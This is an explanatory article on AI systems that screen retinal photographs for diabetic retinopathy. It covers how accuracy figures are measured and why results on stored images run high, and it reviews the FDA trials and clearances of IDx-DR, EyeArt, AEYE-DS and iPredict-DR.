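# AI systems for diagnosing eye disease: from research accuracy to clinical use

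## What is diabetic eye screening, and what is the software asked to do?

Diabetic retinopathy is damage that diabetes does to the blood vessels of the retina, the light-sensitive layer at the back of the eye. It is a leading cause of sight loss among people of working age, but it causes no noticeable symptoms for most of its course. Health services therefore regularly photograph the retinas of people with diabetes and check the pictures for damage. Trained people still do most of this checking, but software can now do part or all of it. In 2018 the US Food and Drug Administration first let a company sell a system that gives a result from the photographs without a clinician checking it. Developers have since turned to other eye diseases, but software for diabetic retinopathy has progressed furthest.

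### How diabetes damages the retina

Over years, high blood sugar damages the small vessels that feed the retina. The UK National Screening Committee's *Automated grading in the Diabetic Eye Screening Programme* (2026), an evidence review for the body that advises British ministers on screening, divides the damage into three stages. In background retinopathy, the vessel walls bulge into tiny pouches (microaneurysms), which look like red dots in a photograph and may leak a little blood. Sight usually stays normal. In pre-proliferative retinopathy, the bleeding is heavier and more widespread. In proliferative retinopathy, so many vessels have closed that the retina is short of blood, and the body compensates by growing new ones in abnormal places. The new vessels are fragile and bleed, and the scars they leave can pull the retina away from the back of the eye.

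Diabetic maculopathy can occur alongside these stages. The same leakage affects the macula, the central part of the retina, which people use for reading and recognising faces. Fluid builds up, the macula swells (macular oedema), and central vision blurs.

The risk of retinopathy rises the longer a person has diabetes. According to the review *Diabetes and the Retina*, 21% of Americans who have had diabetes for less than ten years have some retinopathy, compared with 76% of those who have had it for more than twenty. The share with proliferative disease rises from about 1% to 32%. More severe retinopathy is also more likely to become proliferative within a year. The English grading definitions, *NHS Diabetic Eye Screening Programme* (2025), put this risk at 6.2% near the mild end, 11.3% for moderate disease and 20.7% for moderately severe disease. These figures come from the Early Treatment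 Diabetic Retinopathy Study (ETDRS), an American trial whose severity scale researchers still use.

Diabetic eye disease is well suited to screening because people can pass through its first two stages with normal sight. Patients who wait for symptoms before seeing a doctor often arrive too late for treatment to do more than preserve their remaining sight. Laser treatment and drugs injected into the eye work best before that point. The damage shows up in a colour photograph of the retina, which a technician can take in minutes. The Wilson and Jungner criteria, the usual international test of whether a disease is worth screening for, also require that clinics able to diagnose and treat the disease already exist.

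In England, certifications of blindness from diabetic eye disease fell from 1,334 in 2009/10 to 840 in 2018/19, according to the trade magazine The Ophthalmologist. The national screening programme began in 2003, but diabetes care and eye treatment improved over the same years, so screening can be credited with only part of the fall.

### What happens at a screening visit

The English programme invites people with diabetes aged 12 and over for screening at least once every two years. The visit lasts about half an hour, and *Diabetic eye screening pathway requirements* (2025) sets out its steps. The person first reads letters from a chart to measure the sight in each eye. Drops then widen the pupils, and the person should not drive afterwards. The screener takes two colour photographs of the back of each eye (fundus photographs), one centred on the macula and the other on the optic disc, where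 the optic nerve leaves the eye. Each photograph covers 45 degrees, and a visit produces at least four.

In Scotland, screeners take one photograph per eye and use drops only when a small pupil spoils the picture. This is quicker and more comfortable, but small pupils let in less light. As a result, more images are ungradable, meaning too poor for a person or a program to read.

In England, patients get their results by letter after trained graders have examined the images. Up to three graders look at a set that shows disease. In the quarter to September 2024, 99.1% of letters went out within three weeks, according to the government's *Young person and adult screening KPI data*. People with no disease, or only background disease, come back in 12 months, or in 24 after two such results in a row. Those with worse disease go either to a surveillance clinic, which photographs them every three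 to six months, or to a hospital eye service. Surveillance clinics may also use OCT (optical coherence tomography), a scan that shows the layers of the retina in cross-section. Around 60,000 people were expected to have these scans, according to NHS England's *Digital eye screening for people with diabetes could save hundreds of thousands* (2024). People whose images can't be graded are examined with a slit lamp, a microscope for looking into the eye.

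The weak point is the wait after referral, as only 67.0% of people with an urgent referral saw a hospital specialist within six weeks in that same quarter.

### Reading the grades

Each eye gets an R grade for retinopathy and an M grade for the macula. In England, graders tick the lesions they can see, and the grading software uses fixed rules to determine the grades. *Features-based grading outcomes guidance* (2025) lists these rules. The table compares a shortened version of them with the nearest steps of the international scale that most research uses. Venous beading means veins with an uneven, bead-like outline, and IRMA (intraretinal microvascular abnormalities) are small irregular vessels within the retina.

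| English grade | What the grader sees | Nearest international grade | Usual next step |
|---|---|---|---|
| R0 | No retinopathy | No apparent retinopathy | Routine recall |
| R1 | Any microaneurysm or haemorrhage, below the R2 rules | Mild, and the lower part of moderate, non-proliferative | Routine recall |
| R2L | Eight or more blot haemorrhages, beading in one quadrant of the retina, or slight IRMA | Moderate non-proliferative | Surveillance clinic |
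| R2H | More than 20 haemorrhages or microaneurysms in each of four quadrants, beading in two, or moderate IRMA in one | Severe non-proliferative | Hospital, routine |
| R3A | New vessels, or new bleeding or scarring in front of the retina | Proliferative | Hospital, urgent |
| R3S | Proliferative disease, treated and stable | Proliferative, treated | Surveillance clinic |
| M0 | No maculopathy | No macular oedema | Set by the R grade |
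| M1 | Fatty deposits (exudates) near the centre of the macula, or microaneurysms there with reduced sight | Roughly, macular oedema | Surveillance clinic or hospital, by risk |

In England, referable retinopathy means R2, R3 or M1. This definition doesn't fully match those used in other countries, and the difference affects almost every comparison of results. On the international scale, mild disease means microaneurysms only, so an eye that also has a few haemorrhages counts as moderate. The first US trials of autonomous systems set their cut-off at more-than-mild retinopathy, so they counted such an eye as a positive case. An English grader would give it R1 and a routine recall. Sensitivity figures from US trials and English studies can therefore describe different groups of patients.

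Scottish grades are easy to confuse with English ones, because R3 means referable background disease in Scotland but proliferative disease in England. NHS Scotland's *The Scottish Diabetic Retinopathy Grading System* describes its scale as almost identical to the international one, but adapted for graders who work from photographs and are not ophthalmologists.

For M1, graders rely on exudates and other signs near the swelling, because a flat photograph does not show thickness. Under one M1 rule, a microaneurysm close to the centre counts only if the eye reads 6/12 or worse on the letter chart (roughly half of normal sharpness). A program that receives only the photographs cannot apply that rule.

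### How many people, and how many get screened

The International Diabetes Federation estimates in *Facts & figures* that 589 million adults had diabetes in 2024, 252 million of them undiagnosed, and projects 853 million by 2050. *Diabetic Retinopathy and Current Treatment Approaches* reports that about 22% of people with diabetes have retinopathy and 6% have a form that threatens sight, or 103 million and 28.5 million people in 2020. At the same rate, about 131 million adults would have had retinopathy in 2024.

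The share of people with diabetes who get screened varies widely between countries. England has around four million people on its register, 3.3 million of them in routine screening. In the year to September 2024 it offered 3.20 million people a routine appointment, and 2.63 million (82.3%) attended. Even so, 9.4% of those eligible had not attended for three years. Ireland also has a national programme, but the HSE's *Diabetic RetinaScreen Q1 data report 2026* (2026) put uptake at 54.4%, against a standard of 70%. Poorer countries mostly have no programme. Abou Taha, Dinesen and colleagues (2024), in *Present and future screening programs for diabetic retinopathy*, found that only one of 29 low-income countries had even a partial one.

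The United States has no national programme either. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention count 40.1 million people with diabetes there in *A U.S. Report Card* (2026). *Increase the proportion of adults with diabetes who have a yearly eye exam*, from the federal Office of Disease Prevention and Health Promotion, reports that 66.0% of adults with diagnosed diabetes had a yearly eye examination in 2023, barely up from 64.8% in 2019. The National Committee for Quality Assurance's *Eye Exam for Patients with Diabetes* puts the figure at about half of health-plan members with diabetes in 2022. The two sources cover different groups, and people tend to overstate how recently they had a check-up, so the lower figure is probably nearer the truth for insured people. AI has so far made little difference to examination rates. Michael Abràmoff, who developed the first autonomous system the US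 regulator allowed, told a Retina Today panel in September 2026 that only about 2% of Americans with diabetes get their eye diagnosis from an AI system.

### What the accuracy figures mean

Studies of these systems usually report sensitivity, the share of people with the disease whom the test flags, and specificity, the share of people without it whom the test clears. Suppose 1,000 people are screened and 100 of them have referable disease, close to the 12.2% that a 2026 review in Retinal Physician gives for England. A test with 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity would flag 90 of those 100 and miss ten. It would clear 810 of the 900 people without referable disease and wrongly flag the other 90, so half of the 180 people flagged would not have it.

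That last figure, the share of flagged people who really have the disease, is the positive predictive value. It depends on the test and also on how common the disease is:

PPV = (sensitivity × prevalence) ÷ (sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence))

| People with disease, per 1,000 | True alarms | False alarms | Missed cases | Share of alarms that are true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
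| 60 | 54 | 94 | 6 | 36% |
| 100 | 90 | 90 | 10 | 50% |
| 300 | 270 | 70 | 30 | 79% |

The software is the same in all three rows. The top row matches the rate of sight-threatening disease that Sobha Sivaprasad, an eye specialist on the Retina Today panel, described as usual, about six in 100 people screened. The bottom row is more like a clinic whose patients have had diabetes for decades. Negative predictive value, the share of cleared people who are healthy, falls as the disease becomes more common, from 99.3% in the top row to 95.5% in the bottom row.

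Both measures need a reference standard, the diagnosis that researchers take as true. It usually comes from human graders, so when they are wrong and the software is right, the software is marked wrong. According to the UK National Screening Committee's review, the reference standard in the largest English study was biased towards the first human grader, who was one of the readers being compared.

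The way a study counts ungradable images can change its results. Suppose the software rejects 100 of 1,000 image sets, ten of them from people with disease, and has 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity on the rest. If the researchers leave out the rejects, they report those figures. If they count every reject as a positive result, as a clinic has to, sensitivity rises to 91% and specificity drops to 81%.

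### Three jobs for the software

How much a mistake matters depends on who looks at the photograph after the software does. With an autonomous system, staff in a family doctor's office or diabetes clinic take the photographs, and the result goes straight to the patient without anyone checking it. In the 1,000-person example, 180 people are told they need an eye specialist, 90 of them needlessly. Those 90 have to travel, may worry and perhaps pay a fee, and they take up clinic appointments. The other 820 are told they are clear, but ten of them are not. On the ETDRS figures, about one in nine people with moderate disease, and one in five with moderately severe disease, would reach the proliferative stage before their next photograph a year later.

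Abràmoff argues that this is acceptable because most Americans with diabetes never reach an eye clinic, so the test has to go where they already are. A test that misses one case in ten is a large gain for someone who would otherwise have had no examination, but it may be a loss for someone who would have seen a specialist, if the all-clear persuades them to skip the appointment. Data on the software's use would be needed to tell which of these groups it mostly reaches.

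In triage, the software reads the images first and people read whatever it does not clear. The 90 false alarms now take graders a few minutes, and the patients never hear of them. The ten misses are nearly as serious as before, because graders do not normally see cleared images. Under a 2024 proposal for England, graders would still re-read a random 10% of cleared sets. Here that would be 82 sets, containing on average one of the ten missed cases. The sample is a way to measure the software's miss rate, and it would catch very few of the missed patients.

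Human graders can also miss disease that nobody catches later. In England, a second grader re-reads only 10% of the sets that the first grader passes as normal, and the programme asks its graders for a sensitivity above 85% on referable disease. Triage software should therefore be judged on whether it misses more disease than the grader it replaces. Higher specificity saves graders more work. In the example, they read 180 of the 1,000 sets if specificity is 90%, and 540 if it is 50%.

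The software can also assist a clinician, who reads every photograph with a suggested grade or marked lesions alongside. This arrangement seems safest if the clinician keeps checking each image carefully, because they can correct either kind of error, but it saves the least labour. A clinician who trusts the software may pass an image because the software passed it, and one who has seen hundreds of false alarms may start to dismiss correct ones. Triage has the second problem too. The UK National Screening Committee's review found little evidence on how second graders respond when software sends them more images, and it recommends that any NHS trial measure this.

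## How does the software read a photograph, and how accurate was it on stored images?

Whichever of these jobs the software does, it checks whether a person's photographs are clear enough to grade and whether they show disease. IDx-DR, the system that the US regulator allowed in 2018, uses a separate algorithm for each check. Its maker now sells it as LumineticsCore.

### From photograph to result

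A staff member at a family doctor's office photographs each eye twice, once centred on the macula and once on the optic disc, and sends the four pictures to the company's server. Innolitics' *IDx-DR*, a copy of the regulator's decision summary, specifies at least 1,000 by 1,000 pixels per picture and a single camera model, the Topcon NW400. The first algorithm checks that the pictures show the right part of the retina and that focus, colour balance and exposure are adequate. Within seconds, while the patient is still at the camera, the operator learns whether the set passed and, if it failed, whether the problem was framing or picture quality.

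*Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system* (Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues, 2018) describes a retake protocol in which the operator, after three failed attempts, uses drops to widen the patient's pupils and then has three more tries. The trial's operators had never photographed an eye before and received four hours of training. About 65% of participants needed no retake, and 24% needed drops. Of the 852 people with a reference diagnosis, 33 ended with the output "insufficient quality". The regulator's instructions are to refer such patients to an eye specialist, because a cataract or advanced retinopathy may be blocking the view. Ten of the 33 had more-than-mild retinopathy.

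Once a set passes, the second algorithm analyses the four pictures and gives one result per patient. The developers fixed the operating threshold, the score above which a result counts as positive, before the trial began. According to the American Academy of Ophthalmology (2018), the software returns either a finding of more-than-mild retinopathy, with advice to "refer to an eye care professional", or a negative result, with advice to rescreen in 12 months. The clinician does not see a severity grade.

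Unlike human graders, software always gives the same picture the same score. A new picture of the same eye could still change the result, so the company had several operators photograph 24 people on several cameras. The results agreed on 99.6% of the 240 sets of pictures.

### Hand-built detectors and deep networks

Early programs looked for the same signs as human graders. Engineers wrote one routine to find small, round, dark red spots about the size of a microaneurysm, and another to find bright yellow patches that might be exudates. A simpler program then weighed up the counts. *An interpretable multiple-instance approach for the detection of referable diabetic retinopathy* gives several examples in its review of earlier work, including a system that measured the shape and texture of blood vessels and exudates and passed the measurements to a small neural network.

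Such a program is easy to check because it can mark each spot it counted. But its designers have to foresee every feature and everything that resembles one, such as dust on the lens or a glint from a young person's retina, and the usual result was false alarms. One early program, a forerunner of IDx-DR, flagged 96.8% of referable cases but cleared only 59.4% of the rest on Messidor-2, a public collection of 1,748 photographs from three French hospitals.

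A deep network starts without a list of features to look for. *Development and Validation of a Deep Learning Algorithm* (Gulshan, Peng and colleagues, 2016) describes how a team at Google built one. The network is a mathematical function with 22 million adjustable numbers. It combines neighbouring pixels into small patterns and those into larger ones, then produces separate scores between 0 and 1 for moderate or worse retinopathy, severe or worse retinopathy, referable macular oedema and whether the picture is gradable. In training, the program compares its output for each picture with the grade that doctors gave, and shifts the adjustable numbers slightly to shrink the error. It goes through the whole collection many times.

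The Google team started with a network already trained to sort photographs of everyday objects, which sped up training and improved the results. (Some newer systems start with retinal foundation models, which are networks pretrained on large numbers of ungraded eye images.) A network this large can memorise its training pictures, so the team kept back a fifth of them and stopped training when accuracy on that fifth peaked. They trained ten networks this way and averaged their scores.

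On Messidor-2, the Google system had 96.1% sensitivity and 93.9% specificity. The older program had about the same sensitivity but 59.4% specificity. Different doctors supplied the reference diagnoses for the two tests, but that is unlikely to explain a specificity gap of more than 30 points.

However, nobody can list what the network responds to. Gulshan and colleagues thought it probably recognises microaneurysms and haemorrhages, but acknowledged that it might use signs that doctors ignore. It might also respond to quirks of the cameras, a risk they tried to reduce by using pictures from hundreds of clinics.

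IDx-DR combines the two approaches. It has a separate detector for each kind of lesion, and another program merges their outputs into the final result. Most of the detectors are neural networks, trained on over a million small patches of retina. Abràmoff, a shareholder in the company, and his colleagues argue that this design makes the system less sensitive to small changes in a picture and less likely to be biased by race, because haemorrhages look alike in everyone. Accuracy in the trial did not differ significantly by race or sex, but the trial had 198 participants with the disease and could have missed a modest difference. The Chinese system described in *A deep learning system for detecting diabetic retinopathy across the disease spectrum* (Dai, Wu and colleagues, 2021) also combines lesion detection with grading, and it checks image quality.

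### Setting the threshold

Gulshan and colleagues tested their network on Messidor-2 and on EyePACS-1, a set of 9,963 photographs from American screening sites. They counted an eye as referable if it had moderate or worse retinopathy, or exudates close to the centre of the macula. Because the network gives a score, the team chose two operating thresholds, using only the development photographs. The stricter one matched the ophthalmologists' specificity of about 98%. With the other, the team aimed for a sensitivity of 97%, which suits screening better.

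The table shows what each would mean for the 8,788 gradable photographs in EyePACS-1, 683 of which showed referable disease. The counts in the second row were calculated from the published percentages.

| Threshold | Sensitivity | Specificity | Missed | False alarms | Share of alarms that are true |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stricter | 90.3% | 98.1% | 66 | 150 | 80% |
| Looser | 97.5% | 93.4% | 17 | 535 | 55% |

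The second row has 49 more correctly detected diseased photographs than the first and 385 more false alarms, about eight for each additional detection. The extra false alarms matter little in triage but matter more with an autonomous system.

The rows count photographs rather than people. If a clinic refers anyone with a positive photograph of either eye, a healthy person has two chances of a false alarm. At the looser threshold, the risk of at least one ranges from 6.6% if false alarms always affect both eyes to 12.8% if they occur independently, so specificity per person could be as low as 87%.

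Papers often summarize a network's performance across all possible thresholds in one number, the area under the curve (AUC). It is the chance that a randomly chosen picture with disease scores higher than a randomly chosen picture without it, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. Google's network had an AUC of 0.991 on EyePACS-1 and 0.990 on Messidor-2. The AUC is useful for comparing networks, but it can be high even when the chosen threshold is poorly suited to a clinic's patients.

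### Who decides what the right answer is

Both training and scoring depend on human grades. Google paid 54 ophthalmologists and final-year trainees to grade its 128,175 development photographs, and each photograph received three to seven grades. For the test sets, it used the seven or eight ophthalmologists who had been most consistent with themselves and treated the majority grade as correct. On EyePACS-1, all eight agreed on 85.6% of the photographs without referable disease, but on only 19.6% of those with it.

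Krause, Gulshan and colleagues (2017), in *Grader variability and the importance of reference standards for evaluating machine learning*, looked into why. Three retina specialists separately graded a new set of 1,958 photographs, then discussed each one they disagreed on until they reached agreement, a procedure called adjudication. Three general ophthalmologists graded the same set, and their majority grade differed from the adjudicated grade on 193 photographs. In 36% of these, the ophthalmologists had missed microaneurysms. In 20%, the two groups disagreed about whether a mark was real or an artefact such as dust. In another 16%, they disagreed about whether a red dot was a microaneurysm or a haemorrhage, which can decide whether the patient is referred.

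Each retina specialist working alone found only 74% to 82% of the cases that the adjudicated grades classed as moderate or worse disease. A majority vote of the three found 88%. The missed cases were all moderate, and all 66 photographs with severe or proliferative disease received a majority grade of moderate or higher.

The choice of reference also changes the software's score. When Gulshan and colleagues tested the same finished network against a single doctor's grade per picture, its specificity at 97% sensitivity was 36% lower than when they used all the available grades, about 4.5 per picture.

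Adjudication can also lower the score. The 2016 design had an AUC of 0.952 against the specialists' majority vote and 0.942 against their adjudicated grades, which included faint lesions the majority had missed. One cause was that the Google team had shrunk every photograph to 299 by 299 pixels, so a microaneurysm may cover one pixel or less. Krause and colleagues enlarged the input to 779 by 779 pixels and trained on 1.6 million photographs. They adjudicated only 3,737 photographs, which they used to adjust the design. The AUC rose to 0.986 against both standards.

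*Deep learning versus human graders for classifying diabetic retinopathy severity* reports a test on 25,326 photographs from Thailand's national screening programme, with adjudicated grades as the reference. The software had 97% sensitivity and 96% specificity, compared with 74% and 98% for the programme's graders. The graders' sensitivity was about the same as that of the American specialists working alone, so much of the software's lead comes from checking one person's quick reading against grades reached through long discussion. The lead is still an advantage for patients, because most programmes cannot give every photograph that much attention.

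### The Singapore study of 2017

Researchers in Singapore ran the next large test on photographs from the national screening programme. They trained a network on 76,370 photographs from 2010 to 2013 and tested it on 71,896 from 2014 and 2015. Babić, Tomić and colleagues (2026) give its AUC for referable retinopathy as 0.936 in *A Roadmap for National Diabetic Retinopathy Screening in Croatia*. The team had set the threshold in advance to reach 90% sensitivity, and in the test the network reached 90.5%, with 91.6% specificity.

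Singapore's own graders had about the same sensitivity, 91.2%, but a higher specificity, 99.3%. Only 3% of the photographs showed referable disease, so in 1,000 eyes the software and the graders would each find 27 of the 30 with disease, but the software would raise about 81 false alarms and the graders about seven. The software did better on the most dangerous cases, flagging every eye with severe or proliferative disease, while the graders found 88.5%. The researchers concluded that the software should read first and people should check whatever it flagged. Singapore later built a deep learning system called SELENA+ into its national programme, as *Two Singapore public healthcare AI applications for national screening programs* describes.

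The team also ran the network on ten other collections, from China, Hong Kong, Australia, Mexico, the United States and Singapore. The AUC ranged from 0.889 to 0.983. At the same threshold, sensitivity stayed between 91.8% and 100%, but specificity varied much more, from 92.2% at an Australian eye hospital to 73.3% among Singaporeans of Indian descent. More than a quarter of the healthy eyes in the Indian group would have been wrongly flagged. Different kinds of readers set the reference grades in different places, which explains some of the variation. Even so, a clinic cannot assume that a threshold chosen in one population will give the same balance of errors in another.

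### Why results on stored images run high

Google's figures of 97.5% sensitivity and 93.4% specificity exclude 1,158 of the 9,946 eligible EyePACS-1 photographs, almost 12%, because the doctors judged them not fully gradable. Gulshan and colleagues also reported a second test that included these photographs, in which the network had to flag any photograph that was diseased or ungradable. At the looser threshold, sensitivity was 96.7%, but specificity fell to 84.0%, so the false-alarm rate more than doubled.

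The share of ungradable images depends on the setting. Babić and colleagues put it at 3% to 10% in screening programmes. Using a handheld camera without drops, as field workers in poorer countries often do, cuts the share of gradable images by about 20%, according to *Evaluating a Deep Learning Diabetic Retinopathy Grading System*. Chen and Chen (2026), in *From validation to public health impact*, warn that accuracy on gradable images alone can make a programme look safer than it is. The Thai comparison has this weakness too. The Singapore researchers avoided it by counting ungradable eyes as referable.

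Test collections also tend to have a higher rate of disease than a screening clinic sees. By Google's grading, 14.6% of the Messidor-2 photographs were referable, compared with 3% in Singapore. With the accuracy Google's system had on Messidor-2, 73% of its alarms would be correct at the Messidor-2 rate, but only 33% at the Singapore rate. A collection with many advanced cases can also raise sensitivity, because obvious disease is easier to find. In the IDx-DR trial, the software missed disease in 25 people, all of whom had retinopathy in the lower part of the ETDRS scale.

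Accuracy can also drop when the test pictures come from somewhere new. *Replication study* (2018) describes an attempt to rebuild the Google system from public photographs with one grade each. The rebuilt system's AUC was 0.94 on EyePACS pictures, the same source as its training set, and 0.80 on the French Messidor-2 set, where it found only 73.7% of cases at its high-sensitivity setting. The replicators could not tell whether the cause was the single grades, details missing from the published method or a mistake in one of the studies, and they did not think their result overturned Google's. Google's own network did as well on Messidor-2 as on EyePACS pictures, which suggests that what it had learned was not specific to American clinics. In Singapore, 6,291 of the 14,880 people in the main test had also attended during the training years, but the researchers got similar results when they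 excluded them.

The problem with Messidor-2 is that so many developers have used it. *An explainable ensemble for diabetic retinopathy grading* compares its results with ten earlier works that tested on the set, and *Evaluating commercial multimodal AI for diabetic eye screening* used it to test general-purpose commercial models. Google tested its system on Messidor-2 in 2016 and by 2017 had moved the set into its development data. Developers who know how earlier systems did on a set can keep adjusting until their own system does better, and some of that gain will not carry over to new patients.

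A researcher can also inflate a result by choosing the threshold after seeing the scores. A common choice is the threshold that maximizes Youden's index, where the sum of sensitivity and specificity is highest. An Indian study of 16,247 eyes, *Using deep learning to detect diabetic retinopathy on handheld non-mydriatic retinal images*, reported 93.9% sensitivity and 96.0% specificity at that point. If researchers choose the threshold using the same pictures they report results on, it partly fits chance features of those pictures, and a clinic using it on new patients should expect slightly lower accuracy. The Google and Singapore teams both fixed their thresholds beforehand.

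The last source of inflation is in the reference itself. In most stored-image studies the doctors grade the same flat photographs that the software receives, so disease that the pictures do not show cannot count against it. For the IDx-DR trial, expert photographers took three-dimensional pictures covering more than twice the area, along with OCT scans. The scans found swelling at the centre of the macula in 19 people, and the expert graders had identified only six of them from the photographs. (The software flagged 16 of the 19, though it reports only that a person has more-than-mild disease and does not say which kind.)

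An almost identical version of the software had reached 97% sensitivity on stored images, compared with 87.2% in the trial. Abràmoff and colleagues attribute the drop to the stricter reference standard, the better pictures that the expert photographers took, and enrolling patients as they arrived instead of selecting images afterwards.

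## What must a system prove before it can be sold?

Every company that sells an autonomous system for diabetic retinopathy in the United States first tested it on newly enrolled patients, and the public can read a summary of each trial. European law also requires clinical evidence, but it gives the company and its certifier more discretion, and much of that evidence stays private.

### The first authorisation

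The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) sorts medical devices into three classes by risk. Most medium-risk (class II) devices reach the market through the 510(k) procedure, in which the company shows that its product is substantially equivalent to one already on sale, called the predicate. IDx, the company behind IDx-DR, had no predicate. A new kind of device falls into class III by default, alongside pacemakers, and needs the most demanding form of approval. A company can avoid this through the De Novo route by arguing that its device carries only low or moderate risk. If the FDA agrees, it writes rules for every later device of the same kind.

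IDx filed its request on 12 January 2018. Soon afterwards, the University of Iowa (2018), where the research behind the software began, announced that the FDA had given IDx-DR "Breakthrough Device" status, which speeds up review. The FDA granted the request on 11 April, creating a class II category called the retinal diagnostic software device. Other companies could now use the 510(k) pathway, with IDx-DR as their predicate (BioCentury, *AI diagnostic software gets FDA approval for diabetic retinopathy*).

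Four companies have used the category so far. Innolitics' *Diabetic Retinopathy Detection Device* lists eight FDA decisions: three for IDx-DR, two for Eyenuk's EyeArt, two for AEYE Health's AEYE-DS and one for iHealthScreen's iPredict-DR, on 2 July 2026.

### What the special controls require

Class II devices must meet rules called special controls. The eCFR, the online edition of US federal regulations, lists those for retinal software. A company must describe its algorithms, analyse what could go wrong and plan for cybersecurity. It must test the software under the conditions in which clinics will use it, and report sensitivity, specificity and both predictive values with confidence intervals. If it counts several photographs or eyes from one person, its statistics must account for their similarity. It must also measure how much results vary between operators and cameras, train the operators,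 and check that the training works.

The label must warn that the software gives only a screening result and that the patient needs follow-up care. The company must also state in advance how large a technical change would have to be to affect safety, which matters when it updates the software.

The rule does not specify a minimum accuracy, a reference standard or a number of participants, and it does not require evidence that patients keep more of their sight. Companies therefore set their own targets for each trial, and IDx discussed its targets with the FDA beforehand.

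### The IDx-DR trial

Between January and July 2017, Abràmoff and colleagues enrolled 900 people with diabetes at ten primary care sites across the United States. All were 22 or older and had never been diagnosed with retinopathy. The team excluded anyone with lasting vision loss, blurred vision or floaters, and anyone who had received laser treatment or injections in the eye. The results therefore apply to people without symptoms. IDx paid for the trial, but an outside contractor locked the software before the trial began and held the images and results. IDx had no access until the data were final.

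The reference standard came from the Wisconsin Fundus Photograph Reading Center, which has graded images for many of the large trials of retinopathy treatment. Three of its readers, who did not know the software's results, graded each set of wide, three-dimensional photographs, and the majority decided. A person counted as having more-than-mild retinopathy if either eye scored 35 or higher on the ETDRS scale, or if the photographs showed clinically significant macular oedema.

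Midway through the trial, the team needed more cases to measure sensitivity, so it began recruiting people at higher risk. These were people with high fasting glucose or an HbA1c (a measure of average blood sugar over recent months) above 9%. They made up 319 of the 819 people in the final analysis, and about 32% of them had the disease, compared with 19% of the others.

The software flagged 173 of the 198 people with more-than-mild retinopathy (87.4%) and cleared 556 of the 621 without it (89.5%). The published sensitivity (87.2%) and specificity (90.7%) come from a statistical model. For specificity, the model estimates what the software would have scored without the higher-risk recruits, which slightly raises the figure.

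Abràmoff and colleagues report that sensitivity and specificity both beat their targets of 85% and 82.5%. To pass its formal test, the trial only had to show with 97.5% confidence that sensitivity was above 75% and specificity above 77.5%. The confidence interval for sensitivity runs from 81.8% to 91.2%, so the true figure could be below the 85% target. The lower bound for specificity, 88.3%, is well above its target.

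Abràmoff and colleagues cite earlier studies in which ophthalmologists examined patients' eyes directly and found 33%, 34% and 73% of cases, measured against the same ETDRS standard. The software's 85% target is higher than all three, though it may look low for a test that nobody checks. Part of the doctors' shortfall reflects the method, since they used ophthalmoscopes while the readers who set the standard could study wide photographs at leisure. Still, an ordinary eye examination also misses cases, and the FDA did not have to compare the software with a perfect alternative.

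#### The people left out

Of the 900 participants, eight did not finish the procedures, another 40 had no reference diagnosis, and 33 had pictures too poor for the software to give a result, which left 819. Innolitics' copy of the FDA summary divides the last two groups differently, with 35 lacking a reference diagnosis and 38 lacking a software result.

Abràmoff and colleagues ran a worst-case analysis that assumed the software was wrong about every person without a reference diagnosis. Sensitivity fell to 80.7%, below the 85% target but above the 75% that the trial had to rule out, and specificity fell to 89.8%. The assumption is extreme, and the true effect of the missing diagnoses is almost certainly smaller.

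The label requires referral for the 33 people without a software result, ten of whom had the disease. Counting them all as referrals gives a sensitivity of 88.0% and a specificity of 86.3%. These figures are probably the fairest summary of what a clinic would see, and they show that poor pictures lead to more unnecessary referrals than missed disease.

Nearly half (48%) of the people left out of the analysis had a clouded lens or one that the readers could not grade, compared with 10% of those included. Black participants made up 47% of those left out and 28% of those included. The paper reports no significant difference by race between the two groups, but a gap this large would rarely arise by chance. The overall accuracy figures are therefore a less certain guide for Black patients and for older patients with cataracts.

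### What "substantially equivalent" means

In a 510(k) application, the company compares its device with the predicate. The two must have the same intended use. Their technology can differ if the differences raise no new questions about safety or effectiveness and the company has data showing that its device works.

The FDA accepted several differences between Eyenuk's EyeArt and IDx-DR because the two systems had the same purpose and Eyenuk had run its own trial, according to Innolitics' copy of the summary. EyeArt used different algorithms and cameras, gave a result for each eye instead of one per patient, and added a second result for sight-threatening disease.

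A company does not have to test its software against the predicate on the same patients or match the predicate's accuracy. The FDA cleared iPredict-DR with a sensitivity of 85.6%, below IDx-DR's 87.2%, although the difference is well within the margin of error.

Not every clearance needs a new trial. When the FDA cleared an update of IDx-DR in 2021, the company submitted software and usability tests but no clinical data, according to Innolitics. For the next version, in 2022, it ran the new software on the participants of the 2017 trial, and sensitivity and specificity barely changed.

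The predicate can also be a device that came through 510(k). The handheld version of AEYE-DS used the tabletop version as its predicate, and the tabletop version had used IDx-DR. Critics of 510(k) worry that a chain of small differences can lead to a device very different from the one originally tested. This is less of a concern here than for many devices, because the special controls call for clinical performance data. Each new company has submitted a prospective trial, and AEYE Health submitted another when it changed to a handheld camera.

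### The later trials

Eyenuk began its trial before IDx-DR was on the market and designed it to support its own De Novo request. It enrolled 942 people and analysed 655. The largest excluded groups were 122 people from specialist retina clinics and 96 with a recorded history of retinopathy. Excluding the retina clinic patients made the test more realistic, since family doctors rarely see disease as advanced as theirs. Reading center graders again set the reference standard from wide stereo photographs, this time with two graders per person and a third to settle large differences.

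The summary reports EyeArt's results separately for four groups of patients and counts eyes instead of people. Across all four groups, the software flagged 168 of 178 diseased eyes (94.4%) and cleared 922 of 1,068 healthy ones (86.3%). The software gave no result for another ten diseased eyes, and counting those as misses lowers sensitivity to 89.4%. Counted per person, specificity would be between 75% and 86%.

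Only 45 of the 655 people came from primary care sites while those sites were enrolling everyone in order of arrival, the closest match to ordinary use. EyeArt found all 11 diseased eyes in this group, but with so few eyes, the confidence interval for its sensitivity extends down to 74%. In the much larger primary care group, where staff could favour people at higher risk, it found 92 of 99 diseased eyes. In 2023 the FDA also cleared EyeArt for the Topcon NW400 camera, and Healio (2023) reported 94.4% sensitivity and 91.1% specificity with it.

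AEYE Health tested its tabletop system on 531 people at seven American sites and one in Israel, and analysed the results of 462 of them. The software needs only one photograph per eye, which shortens the visit. It found 53 of the 57 people with disease and cleared 370 of the 405 without it, according to the summary that Innolitics reproduces. With a second photograph of each eye, it found one more case and raised 11 more false alarms.

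AEYE Health also set itself higher targets than IDx had. The lower end of its confidence interval had to be above 82% for sensitivity and above 87% for specificity, and the results were 83.3% and 88.2%. IDx-DR's lower end for sensitivity, 81.8%, would have narrowly missed AEYE Health's target. The regulation allows this inconsistency because it doesn't specify the targets.

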